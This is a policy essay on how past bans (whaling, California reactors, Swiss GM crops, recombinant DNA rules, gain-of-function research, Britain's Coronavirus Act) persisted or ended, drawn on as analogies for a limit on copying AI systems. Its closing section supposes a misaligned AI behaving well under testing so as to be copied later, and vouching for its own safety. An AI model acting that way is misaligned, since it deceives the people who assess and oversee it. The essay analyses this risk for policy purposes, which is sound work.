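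The committee made many of the tests difficult. In some, half the past catches were missing from the records or the surveys counted far too many whales, and in others an epidemic killed much of the stock. The committee compared several methods and in 1991 chose one by the scientist Justin Cooke, according to the Norwegian Computing Center's *Documentation of CLA*. It then tuned the method to leave a stock at about 72 per cent of its original size after 100 simulated years.

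### The refusal in Kyoto

In 1992 the Commission accepted a draft of the procedure but listed further steps to complete before using it. A year later, in Kyoto, it declined to adopt the finished version. Philip Hammond, a British scientist, resigned as chairman of the Scientific Committee. He told The Independent that the Commission had acted for political reasons, not scientific ones (*Head of whaling body quits over 'political move'*). In his resignation letter he complained that the Commission had treated the committee's unanimous advice "with contempt".

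Hammond also pointed out that adopting the procedure would not have ended the moratorium. Members would still have had to agree on whether whalers could kill whales humanely and on how international observers would check catches. They had therefore refused a step that committed them to very little. They may have feared that approving a safe method of setting limits would make a limit of zero harder to defend.

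During the Kyoto meeting, a British minister told the House of Commons that the government's "primary objective" was to keep the moratorium (Hansard, 1993). He said Britain would not consider lifting it without healthy stocks, rigorous inspection and humane killing methods. Norway relied on its earlier objection to the moratorium and allowed its whalers to catch 296 minke whales that year, 160 of them for commercial sale.

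### Inspection talks and the new purpose

The Commission accepted the procedure only in principle in 1994. The International Whaling Commission's *Resolution on the Revised Management Scheme* (1994) calls it the main scientific component of a larger scheme and bars its use until the whole scheme is in the Schedule. The largest missing part was a system of inspection and observation. Members had good reason to want one, because they had just learned that the Soviet Union had concealed large catches, including many blue, humpback and right whales. Later research put the unreported Soviet catch at about 180,000 whales. The resolution asked the scientists to investigate past catch records and study how any errors would affect the procedure.

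A working group started work on the inspection rules in 1994. Seven years later its members still disagreed about how many whaling ships should carry international observers and how to track the ships. They also hadn't settled how quickly crews should report catches, whether to keep a DNA register of every whale killed, how to check whale meat on the market and who would pay. In 2002 a special meeting created three more working groups, on costs, catch verification and compliance. Another group was still trying to finish the scheme when it met in South Korea in 2005, according to the International Whaling Commission's *Report of the Revised Management Scheme Working Group* (2005). In 2006 the Commission accepted that the talks had reached an impasse.

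The Commission's chairman and vice-chairman proposed a compromise in 2010. For ten years the Commission would accept and supervise some whaling if the whaling countries caught far fewer whales. The moratorium, paragraph 10(e), would have stayed in force. According to *The Truth about the Commercial Whaling Moratorium* (Morishita, 2013), the plan failed after campaigners and Australian newspapers attacked it as the end of the moratorium. Joji Morishita represented Japan in the Commission for many years, so he isn't a neutral witness, but he quotes extensively from the Commission's records.

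In September 2018, in Florianópolis, Brazil, Japan proposed a return to limited commercial whaling and a rule that would let a simple majority change the Schedule in some cases. The Commission rejected the package by 41 votes to 27. According to The Canary's *A big win for whales* (2018), the Commission adopted the non-binding Florianópolis Declaration by 40 votes to 27, committing itself to conservation and rejecting the need for commercial whaling. Japan left the Commission on 30 June 2019 and resumed commercial whaling the next day. It stopped hunting in the Antarctic and now hunts only in its own waters, but the Commission no longer has any authority over its catches.

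In 2024, Antigua and Barbuda proposed a resolution to reopen commercial whaling but withdrew it and said it would try again at the next meeting, according to The Tico Times' *Global Whaling Ban Stays in Place After IWC Meeting* (2024). At that meeting, held in Hobart, Australia, in September and October 2026, Antigua and Barbuda and four other countries sponsored a new draft that called for talks on the "sustainable use" of whales. Supporters withdrew it on the last day, according to *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* (2026), by the environmental news site Mongabay. Iceland also still allows whaling, but its government plans to submit a bill in February 2027 that could ban it, according to AsiaOne's *Iceland to consider whaling ban, potentially leaving Norway and Japan isolated* (2026).

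Norway manages its minke whaling with the Commission's Catch Limit Algorithm. Aldrin, Huseby and Schweder (2006), in *Simulation trials for a re-tuned Catch Limit Algorithm*, tested a version with a different long-term target for the stock. Lower targets allow larger catches. According to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *IWC affirms ongoing support for the global moratorium on commercial whaling*, the Commission passed a resolution against the continuing hunts in 2024, partly because the whaling countries were setting their limits less cautiously than it would. Because the Commission had refused to use the algorithm itself, it could not decide how cautiously others would apply it.

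### Did members change the reason for the ban?

Morishita shows that supporters of the whaling moratorium presented it as ordinary resource management while they were seeking votes. In 1974 the United States asked for a ten-year moratorium because the data on whale stocks were uncertain. Sweden said in 1979 that it was ready to discuss reopening whaling based on scientific results. Britain told the International Whaling Commission in 1981 that "what we had in mind is a moratorium and not a permanent ban". Spain called the 1982 proposal a temporary interruption.

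Once the scientists had a method, the case for the ban shifted. In 1994, at the same meeting that accepted the procedure in principle, members created a sanctuary around Antarctica where commercial whaling is illegal "irrespective of the conservation status" of the stocks, so better data could never end that ban. Britain had named its conditions for lifting the moratorium in 1993, but it later came to oppose all whaling except limited hunting by indigenous peoples, according to the UK Government's *The International Whaling Commission*. The procedure itself would forbid hunting of stocks that are still badly depleted, so the need for whales to recover does not explain why every limit has to stay at zero.

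Supporters of the ban reply that the science was always only one condition. The Commission's 2002 account lists "differing attitudes to the acceptability of whaling" among the reasons for the original decision. Britain asked for better killing methods in 1979, long before the procedure existed, so it did not invent that condition to avoid lifting the ban. Inspection was also needed, because an algorithm that uses catch records can tolerate some errors in them, but no catch limit protects whales if crews ignore it and governments hide the true numbers. Whaling countries also resisted some of the controls and costs that other members wanted.

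A reader replied to Hammond in a letter to The Independent, *Politics and science in the whaling debate*, asking whether he expected a minority of whaling nations to dominate the Commission and objecting that computer simulations had not yet convinced people outside his committee. Scientists can estimate how many whales a stock can lose, but they have no special authority to decide whether people should kill them. Many people think whales suffer badly when hunters shoot them with explosive harpoons, or that such intelligent animals should not be hunted at all. Governments may act on those views, even if they adopt them after signing a treaty about managing an industry.

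The dispute over inspection is a good explanation for the ban in the 1990s but a poor one today. Nobody has seriously negotiated the inspection rules since 2006, and some of the ban's defenders now oppose any attempt to finish them. The Animal Welfare Institute (2022) argued that reopening the talks would defy the Florianópolis Declaration, and Wildlife and Countryside Link (2024), a coalition of British conservation groups, urged the government to reject any resolution to restart them. If members don't want to complete the inspection scheme, its absence cannot be their main reason for keeping the ban. Most now seem to keep it because they think commercial whaling is wrong or unnecessary.

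Members were entitled to change their minds about why the ban should stay, but they never had to win a binding vote for the new reason. Paragraph 10(e) already set the catch limits at zero, so they could keep the ban without changing the text. If a limit on AI copying only required regulators to "consider" changes after alignment verification, they could also keep it for a new reason without a binding vote.

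### The three-quarters rule

Caron (1995), in *The International Whaling Commission and the North Atlantic Marine Mammal Commission*, points out that repealing the moratorium takes the same three-quarters majority as adopting it did. The rule required the Commission to reassess the ban, but not to approve it again. Catch limits therefore stay at zero by default, and a minority can keep them there.

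| Year | Question | Votes for and against | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Adopt the moratorium | 25–7 | 78% |
| 2006 | Declare the moratorium no longer necessary | 33–32 | 51% |
| 2018 | Adopt the Florianópolis Declaration | 40–27 | 60% |
| 2024 | Adopt the resolution on commercial whaling | 37–12 | 76% |

Only the 1982 vote changed the Schedule, and it would have failed if two of the five countries that abstained had voted against. The 2006 declaration, which Scoop's *Japan seize majority at whaling commission* describes, gave the whaling side its first majority in decades but had no legal effect. With 65 countries voting, the whaling side would have needed 49 votes to change the rule.

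If the moratorium had needed a three-quarters vote to be renewed in 2018, and countries had voted as they did on the declaration, it would have lapsed. The 2024 vote would have narrowly saved it, but Japan had left by then. Members might have voted differently, or negotiated harder, if the ban had depended on the result.

The same rule also prevents stricter protection. A proposed whale sanctuary in the South Atlantic fell one vote short in 2024 (Kämmerer, *Blog zur IWC-Tagung 2026*, 2026) and failed again in Hobart (Rhein-Zeitung, *«Bittere Bilanz» in Hobart*, 2026). If all 89 members voted on repealing the moratorium, 23 could keep it in force by voting no.

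## California's reactor ban and Switzerland's crop ban: two ways of waiting for evidence

Since 1976, California has banned new nuclear power plants until its Energy Commission finds that there is a permanent way to dispose of their waste. Unlike the whaling moratorium, this ban has a specific test for ending it, though it has no end date. Switzerland has banned the growing of genetically modified (GM) crops since 2005, at first for only five years, and set an end date instead of a test. Both bans are still in force.

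### California's test

Spent reactor fuel stays radioactive for thousands of years. American utilities stored it in pools beside their reactors and expected to send it away for reprocessing, which recovers usable uranium and plutonium. Reprocessing did not develop as they had hoped, and the pools began to fill. California's legislature responded by amending the law under which the Energy Commission licenses power plants.

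The main amendment, which LegalFix's *Section 25524.2* (2019) reproduces, bars new plants until the commission finds that a "demonstrated technology or means" of disposing of high-level nuclear waste exists and that the federal government has approved it. Disposal must be "permanent and terminal", so storage does not count, but the commission could make its finding before anyone had built a disposal site. A companion section sets a similar condition for reprocessing. The law exempted four reactors that utilities were already building at Diablo Canyon and San Onofre.

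A finding would not end the ban at once, because either house of the legislature could reject it within 100 legislative days and make the commission reconsider. If the commission repeated its finding, only a new statute could overrule it, so a single house could delay the end of the ban but not prevent it.

The commission first considered the question in January 1978 and found that the conditions had not been met. Three utilities asked it to reconsider, and it refused that March. *California Energy Commission Order Denying Petition* (attached to a memo by Ryan, 1978) described the January finding as advice to the legislature and noted that the law set no deadline for a final finding. The commission promised to follow federal research and to hear petitions that contained significant new evidence. It listed several federal projects that might change its mind within a few years, including the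 Waste Isolation Pilot Plant in New Mexico. The pilot plant opened in 1999, but it takes waste from nuclear weapons work, not spent fuel from power plants.

### The Supreme Court's decision

Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) and Southern California Edison sued in 1978. They argued that federal law left nuclear safety entirely to the federal government, so California could not use nuclear waste as grounds for banning reactors. A district court agreed, but an appeals court disagreed. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld the ban in *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983).

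The Court held that Congress had divided the responsibility between the federal government, which regulates radiation safety, and the states, which decide whether they need a power plant and whether it is worth the money. California said its reason was economic. Without a way to dispose of the waste, reactors might have to shut down when their storage pools filled up, and nobody could predict what disposal would eventually cost. The Court accepted this explanation, which Tarlock (1983) says in *California Need Not Go Nuclear* surprised many observers. Two justices would also have let states ban reactors for safety reasons.

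The ban's legal basis is economic and the test for lifting it concerns waste, so evidence that a new reactor is safe would not end it. A manufacturer could prove that its design cannot melt down and still be unable to build it in California.

The case also showed how an open-ended ban can discourage investment. Planning and building a nuclear plant took 12 to 14 years, and PG&E had spent at least $10 million on one project before it even filed a notice with the commission. The commission could still accept applications, but few companies would spend that much in the hope that a finding would arrive in time. AI copying would resume much faster, because an owner could start thousands of instances within hours of a limit ending. A mistaken finding about alignment could therefore do harm long before anyone could correct it.

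### Fifty years without a finding

In 1982 Congress made the federal government responsible for permanent disposal, and it was supposed to start taking spent fuel by 1998. Congress later chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the site. Nevada fought the decision, the Obama administration tried to withdraw the licence application in 2010, and Congress stopped funding the project soon afterwards. The California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications' *AB 2647* (2026) also lists technical and managerial problems and rising costs as causes. It reports that neither the Energy Commission nor the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission has ever found that a demonstrated disposal technology exists.

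Companies that want to build reactors can do very little about this, because they can't open a federal disposal site or make a federal agency approve a disposal method. Finland has built a deep repository for spent fuel, which is good evidence that disposal is possible, but California's law requires American approval. The federal government still has no site, even though it has paid utilities more than $10 billion in damages for missing the 1998 deadline. A copy limit could get stuck in the same way if lifting it required a government agency to approve a method of alignment verification and the agency never did.

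California's legislature could have repealed the ban at any time, so the lack of a federal waste site doesn't fully explain why it has lasted. Many opponents of nuclear power had objections that a waste site would not have answered. Canary Media traces part of the movement to peace campaigners who could do little about the arms race and turned to civilian reactors instead. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island added to public fear. Construction costs also rose steeply, and American utilities ordered almost no reactors for the next three decades. For much of that time the ban probably prevented little construction, so few people had a strong reason to fight it.

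That has changed because California wants all its electricity to be carbon-free by 2045. In 2026 Assemblymember Lisa Calderon introduced a bill, AB 2647, to exempt reactors with federally licensed designs from the ban. Days before the bill's first committee hearing, lawmakers replaced the exemption with a study (Davis Vanguard, 2026). Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 30 September. Calderon said the study would help the state "make a new choice" (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs legislation to accelerate California's fusion industry*, 2026).

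The Energy Commission has until 1 January 2028 to finish the study, which must include recommended changes to the ban, according to GovBuddy's *AB 2647* (2026). The new law also allows state agencies to consider new reactors in their planning despite the ban. Calderon says the agencies left nuclear power out of their 2021 forecasts because of the ban. If so, the ban had discouraged the state from working out what it was losing by keeping the ban.

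### The states that repealed their bans

Rhode Island restricted new reactors in 1974, and thirteen other states, including California, followed, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026). Many made construction wait for a permanent federal waste disposal site, while others required the consent of voters or legislators. Six states have since repealed their restrictions completely: Wisconsin (2016), Kentucky (2017), Montana (2021), West Virginia (2022), and Illinois and New Jersey (both 2026) (Nuclear Energy Institute, *Nuclear Moratoriums 101*).

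States ended their bans because legislators wanted more electricity, lower carbon emissions and new jobs. The country still has no permanent disposal site for nuclear waste. New Jersey's old law had required a permanent way to dispose of the waste, which only the federal government could provide. Under the new law, officials can approve a plant if its owner stores the waste safely and follows federal rules, as Nuclear News' *New Jersey moves on from de facto nuclear moratorium* (2026) explains. Kentucky had already made a similar change, according to Bloomberg Government's *NJ Opens Door to Nuclear, as NY Lawmakers Weigh Hitting Pause*.

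Legislators may reasonably have concluded that the old condition was stricter than necessary, since utilities have stored spent fuel at reactor sites for decades without serious harm to the public. But they may also have cared less about waste once they needed the electricity. A legislature might likewise drop a requirement to verify alignment because companies and voters wanted more AI services, even if nobody had learned how to do so.

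World Nuclear News' *Three US states pave way for new nuclear* lists eight states with long-standing moratoriums: California, Hawaii, Maine, Massachusetts, Minnesota, Oregon, Rhode Island and Vermont. Kaufman's *States Are Lifting Bans On Nuclear Power* (2026) reports that a study in Hawaii recommended in December 2025 that the state keep its ban. California's study could also recommend keeping the ban there.

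### Switzerland's five extensions

On 27 November 2005, 55.7 per cent of Swiss voters and a majority in every canton approved a five-year ban on GM crops and farm animals, which went into the constitution as a temporary provision. The ban covers commercial growing, but researchers can still run field trials and companies can sell GM products as food or animal feed, according to the Swiss Expert Committee for Biosafety's *Marketing of genetically modified organisms*. Since the law allows people to eat GM food, the ban can't rest mainly on a fear that the food is dangerous.

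Parliament has extended the ban five times:

| Decided | New end date | Main reason for the extension |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | November 2013 | Time to finish a research programme |
| 2012 | End of 2017 | Consumer opposition and little benefit to farmers |
| 2017 | End of 2021 | Continued lack of demand |
| 2022 | End of 2025 | Time to decide how to regulate gene editing |
| 2025 | End of 2030 | Time to finish the law on gene editing |

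The government proposed the first extension in July 2009 to allow time to develop "scientific principles", according to the Swiss Federal Council's *GMO-free agriculture* (2009). Parliament moved the ban from the constitution into an ordinary law, and the Swiss have not voted on it since. Before the 2017 extension, the government also proposed rules for growing GM and other crops in separate areas. Parliament extended the ban and rejected the rules, although the lack of such rules was one of the arguments for keeping the ban.

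By 2022 the debate had moved to gene editing, which can change a plant's own genes without adding any from another species. The ETH Board's *Gene Technology Act* reports that Parliament extended the ban again and told the government to propose, by mid-2024, a way to approve such plants according to their risk. One critic in the upper house called the ban a "complete innovation blockade", according to the campaign site Wild beim Wild.

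The government missed the deadline. In September 2024 it announced that it would draft a special law and send it to parliament in early 2026, according to the news service Swissinfo. A parliamentary committee wanted to extend the ban only to the end of 2027, but the government asked for an extension to 2030, and parliament agreed. The lower house approved it by 153 votes to 42, as Bluewin's *National Council wants to extend genetic engineering moratorium by five years* reports, and nobody in the upper house voted against it.

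### What NRP 59 found

The research programme behind the first extension was NRP 59, the Swiss National Science Foundation's study of the benefits and risks of GM plants. The government commissioned the programme soon after the 2005 vote, and it funded about thirty projects. In the best-known project, scientists grew wheat with added genes for resistance to mildew, a fungal disease, and studied the wheat's effects on insects and soil life. Masked activists destroyed part of the trial in 2008. Some of the modified wheat did well in a greenhouse, but outdoors it produced less grain than ordinary wheat.

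NRP 59 published its conclusions in August 2012. It found no evidence that genetic modification in itself harmed health or the environment. Problems could arise from how farmers used a crop, such as by spraying one weedkiller so often that weeds became resistant. The programme also concluded that GM and conventional crops could grow in the same country under suitable rules, but it expected Swiss farmers to gain little from the GM crops then available.

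Four months later, parliament extended the ban to 2017, although the research it had waited for gave no safety reason for a general ban. Supporters relied on other objections, which more safety research can't settle. Most consumers did not want GM food, and many farmers thought they could charge more for food from a country without GM crops. VLOG's *Switzerland extends moratorium*, a statement from a German trade group for GM-free food, made the same kind of argument about a later extension: "Genetic engineering and Swiss alp cheese simply do not fit."

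The end date did make parliament vote regularly, which California's law never did. But without the ban, each GM crop would still have needed a federal licence, so parliament could have relied on licensing to stop dangerous crops. It kept the ban anyway, which suggests that most members wanted to prevent GM farming in general, whatever the risk of a particular crop.

### The case for waiting

Defenders of both bans can reply that a democracy may consider more than safety. Swiss voters chose the crop ban, and their representatives have renewed it by large majorities. A country may prefer a certain kind of farming, just as it may protect old buildings that could be demolished safely. This is a good argument for a permanent ban that people openly choose, but a weaker one for repeated temporary bans whose official purpose is to gain time, because the public never gets a clear decision on whether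 to allow GM farming.

In California, the ban's defenders also argue that the original problem remains. Haakon Williams, director of the anti-nuclear Committee to Bridge the Gap, says in Sierra Daily News' *Committee to Bridge the Gap Supports California Nuclear Moratorium* that the ban has always depended on finding a safe way to dispose of the waste. Opponents of AB 2647 point out that nobody can know the full cost of nuclear power until the government has chosen a disposal method. On this view, fifty years without a finding mean that the condition has worked. The argument would be stronger if California had applied the same reasoning to Diablo Canyon, which has added to the waste since 1985 and whose life the state has already extended once.

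Both groups also argue that waiting does little harm. NRP 59's finding that farmers' gains were small supports this for Switzerland, at least for the crops of 2012. In California, renewable sources produced 70 per cent of the electricity generated in the state last year, up from about 49 per cent in 2020 (Penn, 2026, *Why California Is Reconsidering Its Decision to Shun Nuclear Power*). Opponents of new reactors say that solar and wind power with batteries is cheaper and faster to build. Supporters reply that the last part of the switch to clean power will be the hardest, because the state also needs electricity on still nights. If they are right, waiting will do more harm as 2045 approaches, and the same ban that did little harm in 1990 could do much more.

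Imports reduce the cost of both bans. Swiss farms can use imported GM feed, and Californian utilities own part of a nuclear plant near Phoenix that supplies some of California's power. If a country limited AI copying, its users could likewise buy AI services from countries without a limit, which would make the limit easier to tolerate and so easier to keep. But the nuclear plant's waste stays in Arizona, whereas a misaligned AI system running abroad could still reach computers in the country with the limit.

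## Restrictions that ended: recombinant DNA research and Britain's Coronavirus Act

In July 1974 eleven American scientists asked colleagues around the world to stop some genetic engineering experiments until somebody had assessed the dangers. Like California's reactor ban, the halt had a condition for ending it but no end date, yet it ended in seven months. Strict laboratory rules replaced it, and by 1982 the US government had lifted most of those too. Britain's Coronavirus Act 2020 did have an end date, and most of its emergency powers had ended by then.

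### The halt of 1974

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined from different organisms. In the early 1970s they learned to splice a foreign gene into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, and put the plasmid into a bacterium, which copied the gene every time it divided. Most used *Escherichia coli*, a species that also lives in the human gut. If altered bacteria escaped from a laboratory, they might spread resistance to antibiotics or genes from viruses that cause cancer.

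Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxin-making abilities they did not already have. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. The halt was to last until scientists had better evaluated the hazards or found adequate ways to stop the recombinant DNA spreading, so better containment could end it even if the danger remained uncertain. The letter also called for an international meeting early the next year, so scientists would soon have to reconsider the halt.

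The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* reports that many scientists protested the halt, but all of them observed it. In February 1975, about 150 people met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. On the last morning they agreed by a large majority that "the pause is over" and that work should proceed with safeguards. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, reports that only four or five people voted against the final recommendations. One was James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter but now wanted research to resume without such detailed restrictions.

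Most of the people voting wanted to do the experiments themselves. A group called Science for the People sent the conference an open letter arguing that molecular biologists could not regulate their own field wisely, and asking for the halt to continue until the public had a say. The conference did not formally discuss the letter.

### Graded containment

The scientists at Asilomar replaced the halt with graded precautions. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) sorted experiments into four levels of risk and matched each to a level of containment. The scientists wanted precautions to be strictest at first and to change as methods improved and knowledge grew. They still advised against a few experiments altogether, including copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens.

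The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of the research, turned this scheme into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines ranked physical containment from P1 to P4 and biological containment from EK1 to EK3. P1 meant ordinary good laboratory practice. P2 added safety cabinets, P3 added low air pressure to keep germs in, and P4 added airlocks and showers on leaving. EK1 meant using a standard laboratory strain called K-12, which rarely settles in the human gut. EK2 required scientists to weaken the strain so that only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. EK3 also required animal tests to confirm this.

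Researchers could use weaker physical containment if they used stronger biological containment, and vice versa. To copy random fragments of primate DNA, for example, they needed either a P4 laboratory with EK2 bacteria or a P3 laboratory with EK3 bacteria. According to *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977), nobody had submitted an EK3 system for approval by January 1977. In practice, then, this work required one of the country's few P4 laboratories.

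Some cities added their own restrictions. In July 1976 the council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to suspend work at the higher containment levels for three months, and later extended the suspension. It appointed a board of local residents, none of whom worked on recombinant DNA, to study the question. The board recommended allowing the research with some extra precautions, and the council agreed in February 1977.

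### From strict rules to exemptions

The NIH guidelines required a review at least once a year. Within six months, Donald Fredrickson, then director of NIH, thought they clearly needed revision. But in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, he describes them as "practically frozen" for two and a half years, partly because he and his colleagues had not included a procedure for changing them. Members of Congress introduced a dozen bills to regulate the research, and environmental campaigners went to court to stop it. NIH proposed new rules in September 1977, held a hearing, revised them and held another hearing. The new rules took effect in January 1979.

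The new version included a procedure. Anyone's proposed change had to appear in the official gazette at least 30 days before a meeting of the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee. The committee discussed it in public and made a recommendation, and the NIH director decided. Its early members were nearly all scientists, but in December 1978 the government added 14 people, six of them from outside biology. After that the rules changed quickly, as Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, records:

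| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| January 1979 | Exempted many experiments and lowered containment for others |
| January 1980 | Lowered physical containment for some work with K-12, the strain used in about 80 per cent of studies |
| November 1980 | Lowered containment again and changed the reporting rules |
| July 1981 | Exempted research with K-12 and a few other hosts |
| April 1982 | Kept the rules compulsory for institutions with NIH funding, with prior review of certain experiments |

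In 1981 Allan Campbell and David Baltimore, another signatory of the 1974 letter, proposed making the guidelines voluntary. The committee sent the idea to a working group, which rejected it. In February 1982 the committee voted 17–3 for an alternative from the group's chair, Susan Gottesman, that kept the guidelines compulsory.

Much of the evidence for relaxing the rules concerned K-12. In June 1977 specialists met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to pool what they knew about it. Fredrickson regretted that experts on infection had played such a small part in writing the original rules, because they better understood how unlikely K-12 was to cause an epidemic. By 1978 American scientists had also completed more than 250 investigations with recombinant DNA, but a lack of accidents under strict containment is weak evidence about what would happen without it. The knowledge of how K-12 behaves therefore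 mattered more. By December 1979 Paul Berg, the first signatory of the 1974 letter, no longer had any real concern about copying DNA with K-12.

NIH scientists also ran a direct test, putting DNA from polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in rodents, into K-12 and exposing animals to the bacteria. NIH presented the results as reassuring, but the historian Susan Wright objected to the design of the tests. The environmental magazine Grist quotes a participant in a planning meeting as saying, "It's molecular politics, not molecular biology", and reports that the weakened bacteria still gave some animals tumours. *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy* (Wright, 2016) traces the rise and fall of the controls in the United States and Britain. Wright rejects the simple view that the controls fell because the facts had come in, since much was still uncertain.

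Wright is probably right that evidence alone was not enough. Universities wanted to compete, drug companies hoped to make insulin in bacteria, and in June 1980 the Supreme Court allowed patents on engineered organisms. But these interests had existed, in weaker form, while the rules were frozen. The difference in 1979 was that a committee could act on new evidence one type of experiment at a time. It also helped that the rules were conditions of funding, which NIH could relax without an Act of Congress. Scientists had lobbied hard against the bills of 1977 and 1978, none of which passed.

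The later record supports the relaxation. The National Academies reported that the feared hazards had not appeared and that scientists could do most experiments at the lowest containment levels, though questions remained about deliberately releasing engineered organisms. The guidelines themselves never ended, but after fifty years they restrict scientists much less than they did in 1976. In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing them with a policy covering all biohazards, with lighter rules for low-risk work.

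### The gain-of-function pause

A later restriction on biology research took longer to end and then came back. Gain-of-function research gives a germ new abilities, such as spreading more easily between mammals. In October 2014, after safety failures at federal laboratories, the U.S. Government (2014) stopped new funding for such work on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. It promised to lift the pause after adopting a new policy, and allowed six months for expert advice and three for writing it.

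Officials took more than three years to produce the new policy. Unlike the disposal method in California's law, the policy was something they could produce themselves, but the pause continued when they were late. NIH lifted the pause in December 2017 because the health department had issued a framework for reviewing risky projects before funding them, according to the agency's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017). Some scientists were relieved and planned to restart their experiments, according to CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*.

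The settlement lasted less than eight years. Critics thought the review too weak, and many more people sided with them because they suspected that Covid-19 had escaped from a laboratory. The Biden administration wrote a stricter policy that was due to start on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, Donald Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. His order also suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function work in the meantime. The libertarian magazine Reason (2025) reported in September that the deadline had passed without a new policy.

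Officials released the policy on 28 July 2026, according to NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), almost 15 months after the order. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for research that makes germs more dangerous in any of seven ways and could seriously harm society. An independent body must review projects that might fall under the ban. The suspension continues until agencies have issued their own guidance, due by January 2027, and set up the review system. The White House science office must review the policy at least every four years, but the ban has no end date and no condition for lifting it.

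K-12 helps explain why restrictions took a different course in the two fields. Scientists could show that this weakened laboratory strain survives poorly outside the lab, and most of them could do their work with it. Gain-of-function researchers often study the traits that make a virus dangerous, so removing them would defeat the purpose of the experiment. The main fear is also of a rare accident with enormous consequences, so years without one do little to settle whether the research is safe.

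### The Coronavirus Act 2020

The British government introduced the Coronavirus Bill on 19 March 2020. The House of Commons passed it in a day without a recorded vote, and it became law on 25 March. It let police detain people who might be infectious, allowed ministers to ban gatherings and close schools, and relaxed rules on inquests, sick pay and other matters. Most of these provisions would expire after two years, but ministers could end any of them sooner or extend them by up to six months at a time.

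The original bill did not require regular votes. After MPs from several parties objected, the government agreed that the Commons would vote every six months on whether to continue the temporary provisions. If MPs voted against continuing them, ministers had 21 days to end them. As with Britain's older terrorism laws, MPs could only accept or reject the provisions as a whole.

| Vote | Result |
|---|---|
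| 30 September 2020 | Continue, 330–24 |
| 25 March 2021 | Continue, 484–76 |
| 19 October 2021 | Continue, without a recorded vote |

None of the votes came close to ending the Act, but the first one led to a concession. Dozens of Conservative MPs threatened to rebel, and to win them over the health secretary promised that, wherever possible, Parliament would vote on major national restrictions before they took effect. Ministers also dropped some powers early. In December 2020 they ended a provision, never brought into force in England, that would have let one doctor instead of two approve the detention of a mental health patient. A year later they ended the powers to detain infectious people and ban gatherings. Police had used the detention power wrongly in every case that prosecutors checked.

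Most of what remained of the Coronavirus Act expired in March 2022. The government extended a few provisions on courts, inquests and sick pay for six months, and Parliament made some of the court changes, such as wider use of video hearings, permanent. These changes were minor compared with the permanent anti-terrorism laws in Britain and France.

But ministers made nearly all the rules on staying at home, closing shops and meeting friends under a different law, the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984, which Parliament had amended in 2008 to cover new epidemics. Unlike the Coronavirus Act, the 1984 Act has no expiry date and no six-monthly vote. Ministers could bring urgent regulations into force before Parliament had seen them, though the regulations lapsed after 28 days, excluding long recesses, unless both houses approved them. MPs first debated England's lockdown rules on 4 May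 2020, almost six weeks after the rules began. Ministers chose not to use a general emergency law from 2004, which had tighter limits, including a 30-day expiry for any regulations.

### Why these restrictions ended

England's last domestic Covid restriction, the duty of infected people to isolate, ended in February 2022, a month before the Coronavirus Act's main expiry date. It was imposed under the 1984 Act, which had no expiry date to force ministers to lift it. The Coronavirus Act's two-year limit therefore can't be the main reason that lockdown ended. It may have mattered more for powers in the 2020 Act that few voters knew about and that ministers might otherwise have left in place.

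Lockdown burdened nearly everyone. Voters could not see their parents or open their businesses, and they complained to their MPs. In December 2021 almost a hundred Conservative MPs voted against requiring Covid passes at large venues, and the government dropped the requirement the next month. The laws against terrorism in Northern Ireland, Britain and France mostly burdened minorities, whom a majority could outvote at every renewal. Vaccines also gave politicians a reason to lift the rules, which anyone could check against the figures for deaths and hospital admissions. In 2021 the government used these figures to help decide when to lift England's lockdown, in four steps at least five weeks apart. It delayed the last step by four weeks when a new variant spread.

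The restrictions on recombinant DNA research did voters almost no visible harm, so support for relaxing them had to come from elsewhere. The restricted scientists were few, but they were respected, well organised and close to the people who made the decisions. They sat on the committee and knew more about the danger than almost anyone else. Graded levels of restriction made their task easier because nobody had to declare the whole technology safe. The committee could relax the rules for the best-understood bacterium first, wait for results and then go on to the next.

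Both restrictions ended partly because the danger did. An outbreak traced to a recombinant DNA laboratory in 1978 would surely have stopped the relaxation. But commercial whaling stayed banned after scientists had found a cautious way to set catches, and Switzerland kept its ban on growing genetically modified crops after a research programme produced reassuring results. Evidence that a danger is smaller than feared seems to help most where powerful people already want the restriction gone and officials can lift it in parts.

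### A digital mind's position

A digital mind under a copy limit could only partly rely on powerful groups to help end it. AI companies would be arguing for their own freedom, as the biologists did, and would have little reason to support copies that might refuse to work.

Evidence about AI would also be harder to use. A misaligned AI system might behave well in a test in order to be copied later, whereas K-12 bacteria do not behave differently because a scientist is watching. Officials gave weight to the biologists' own knowledge, but a digital mind's assurance that it was safe would be weak evidence, because a dangerous one would have reason to say the same. Researchers might look for signs inside the system instead, but the public would have to trust their interpretation, whereas falling hospital admissions needed much less explanation.

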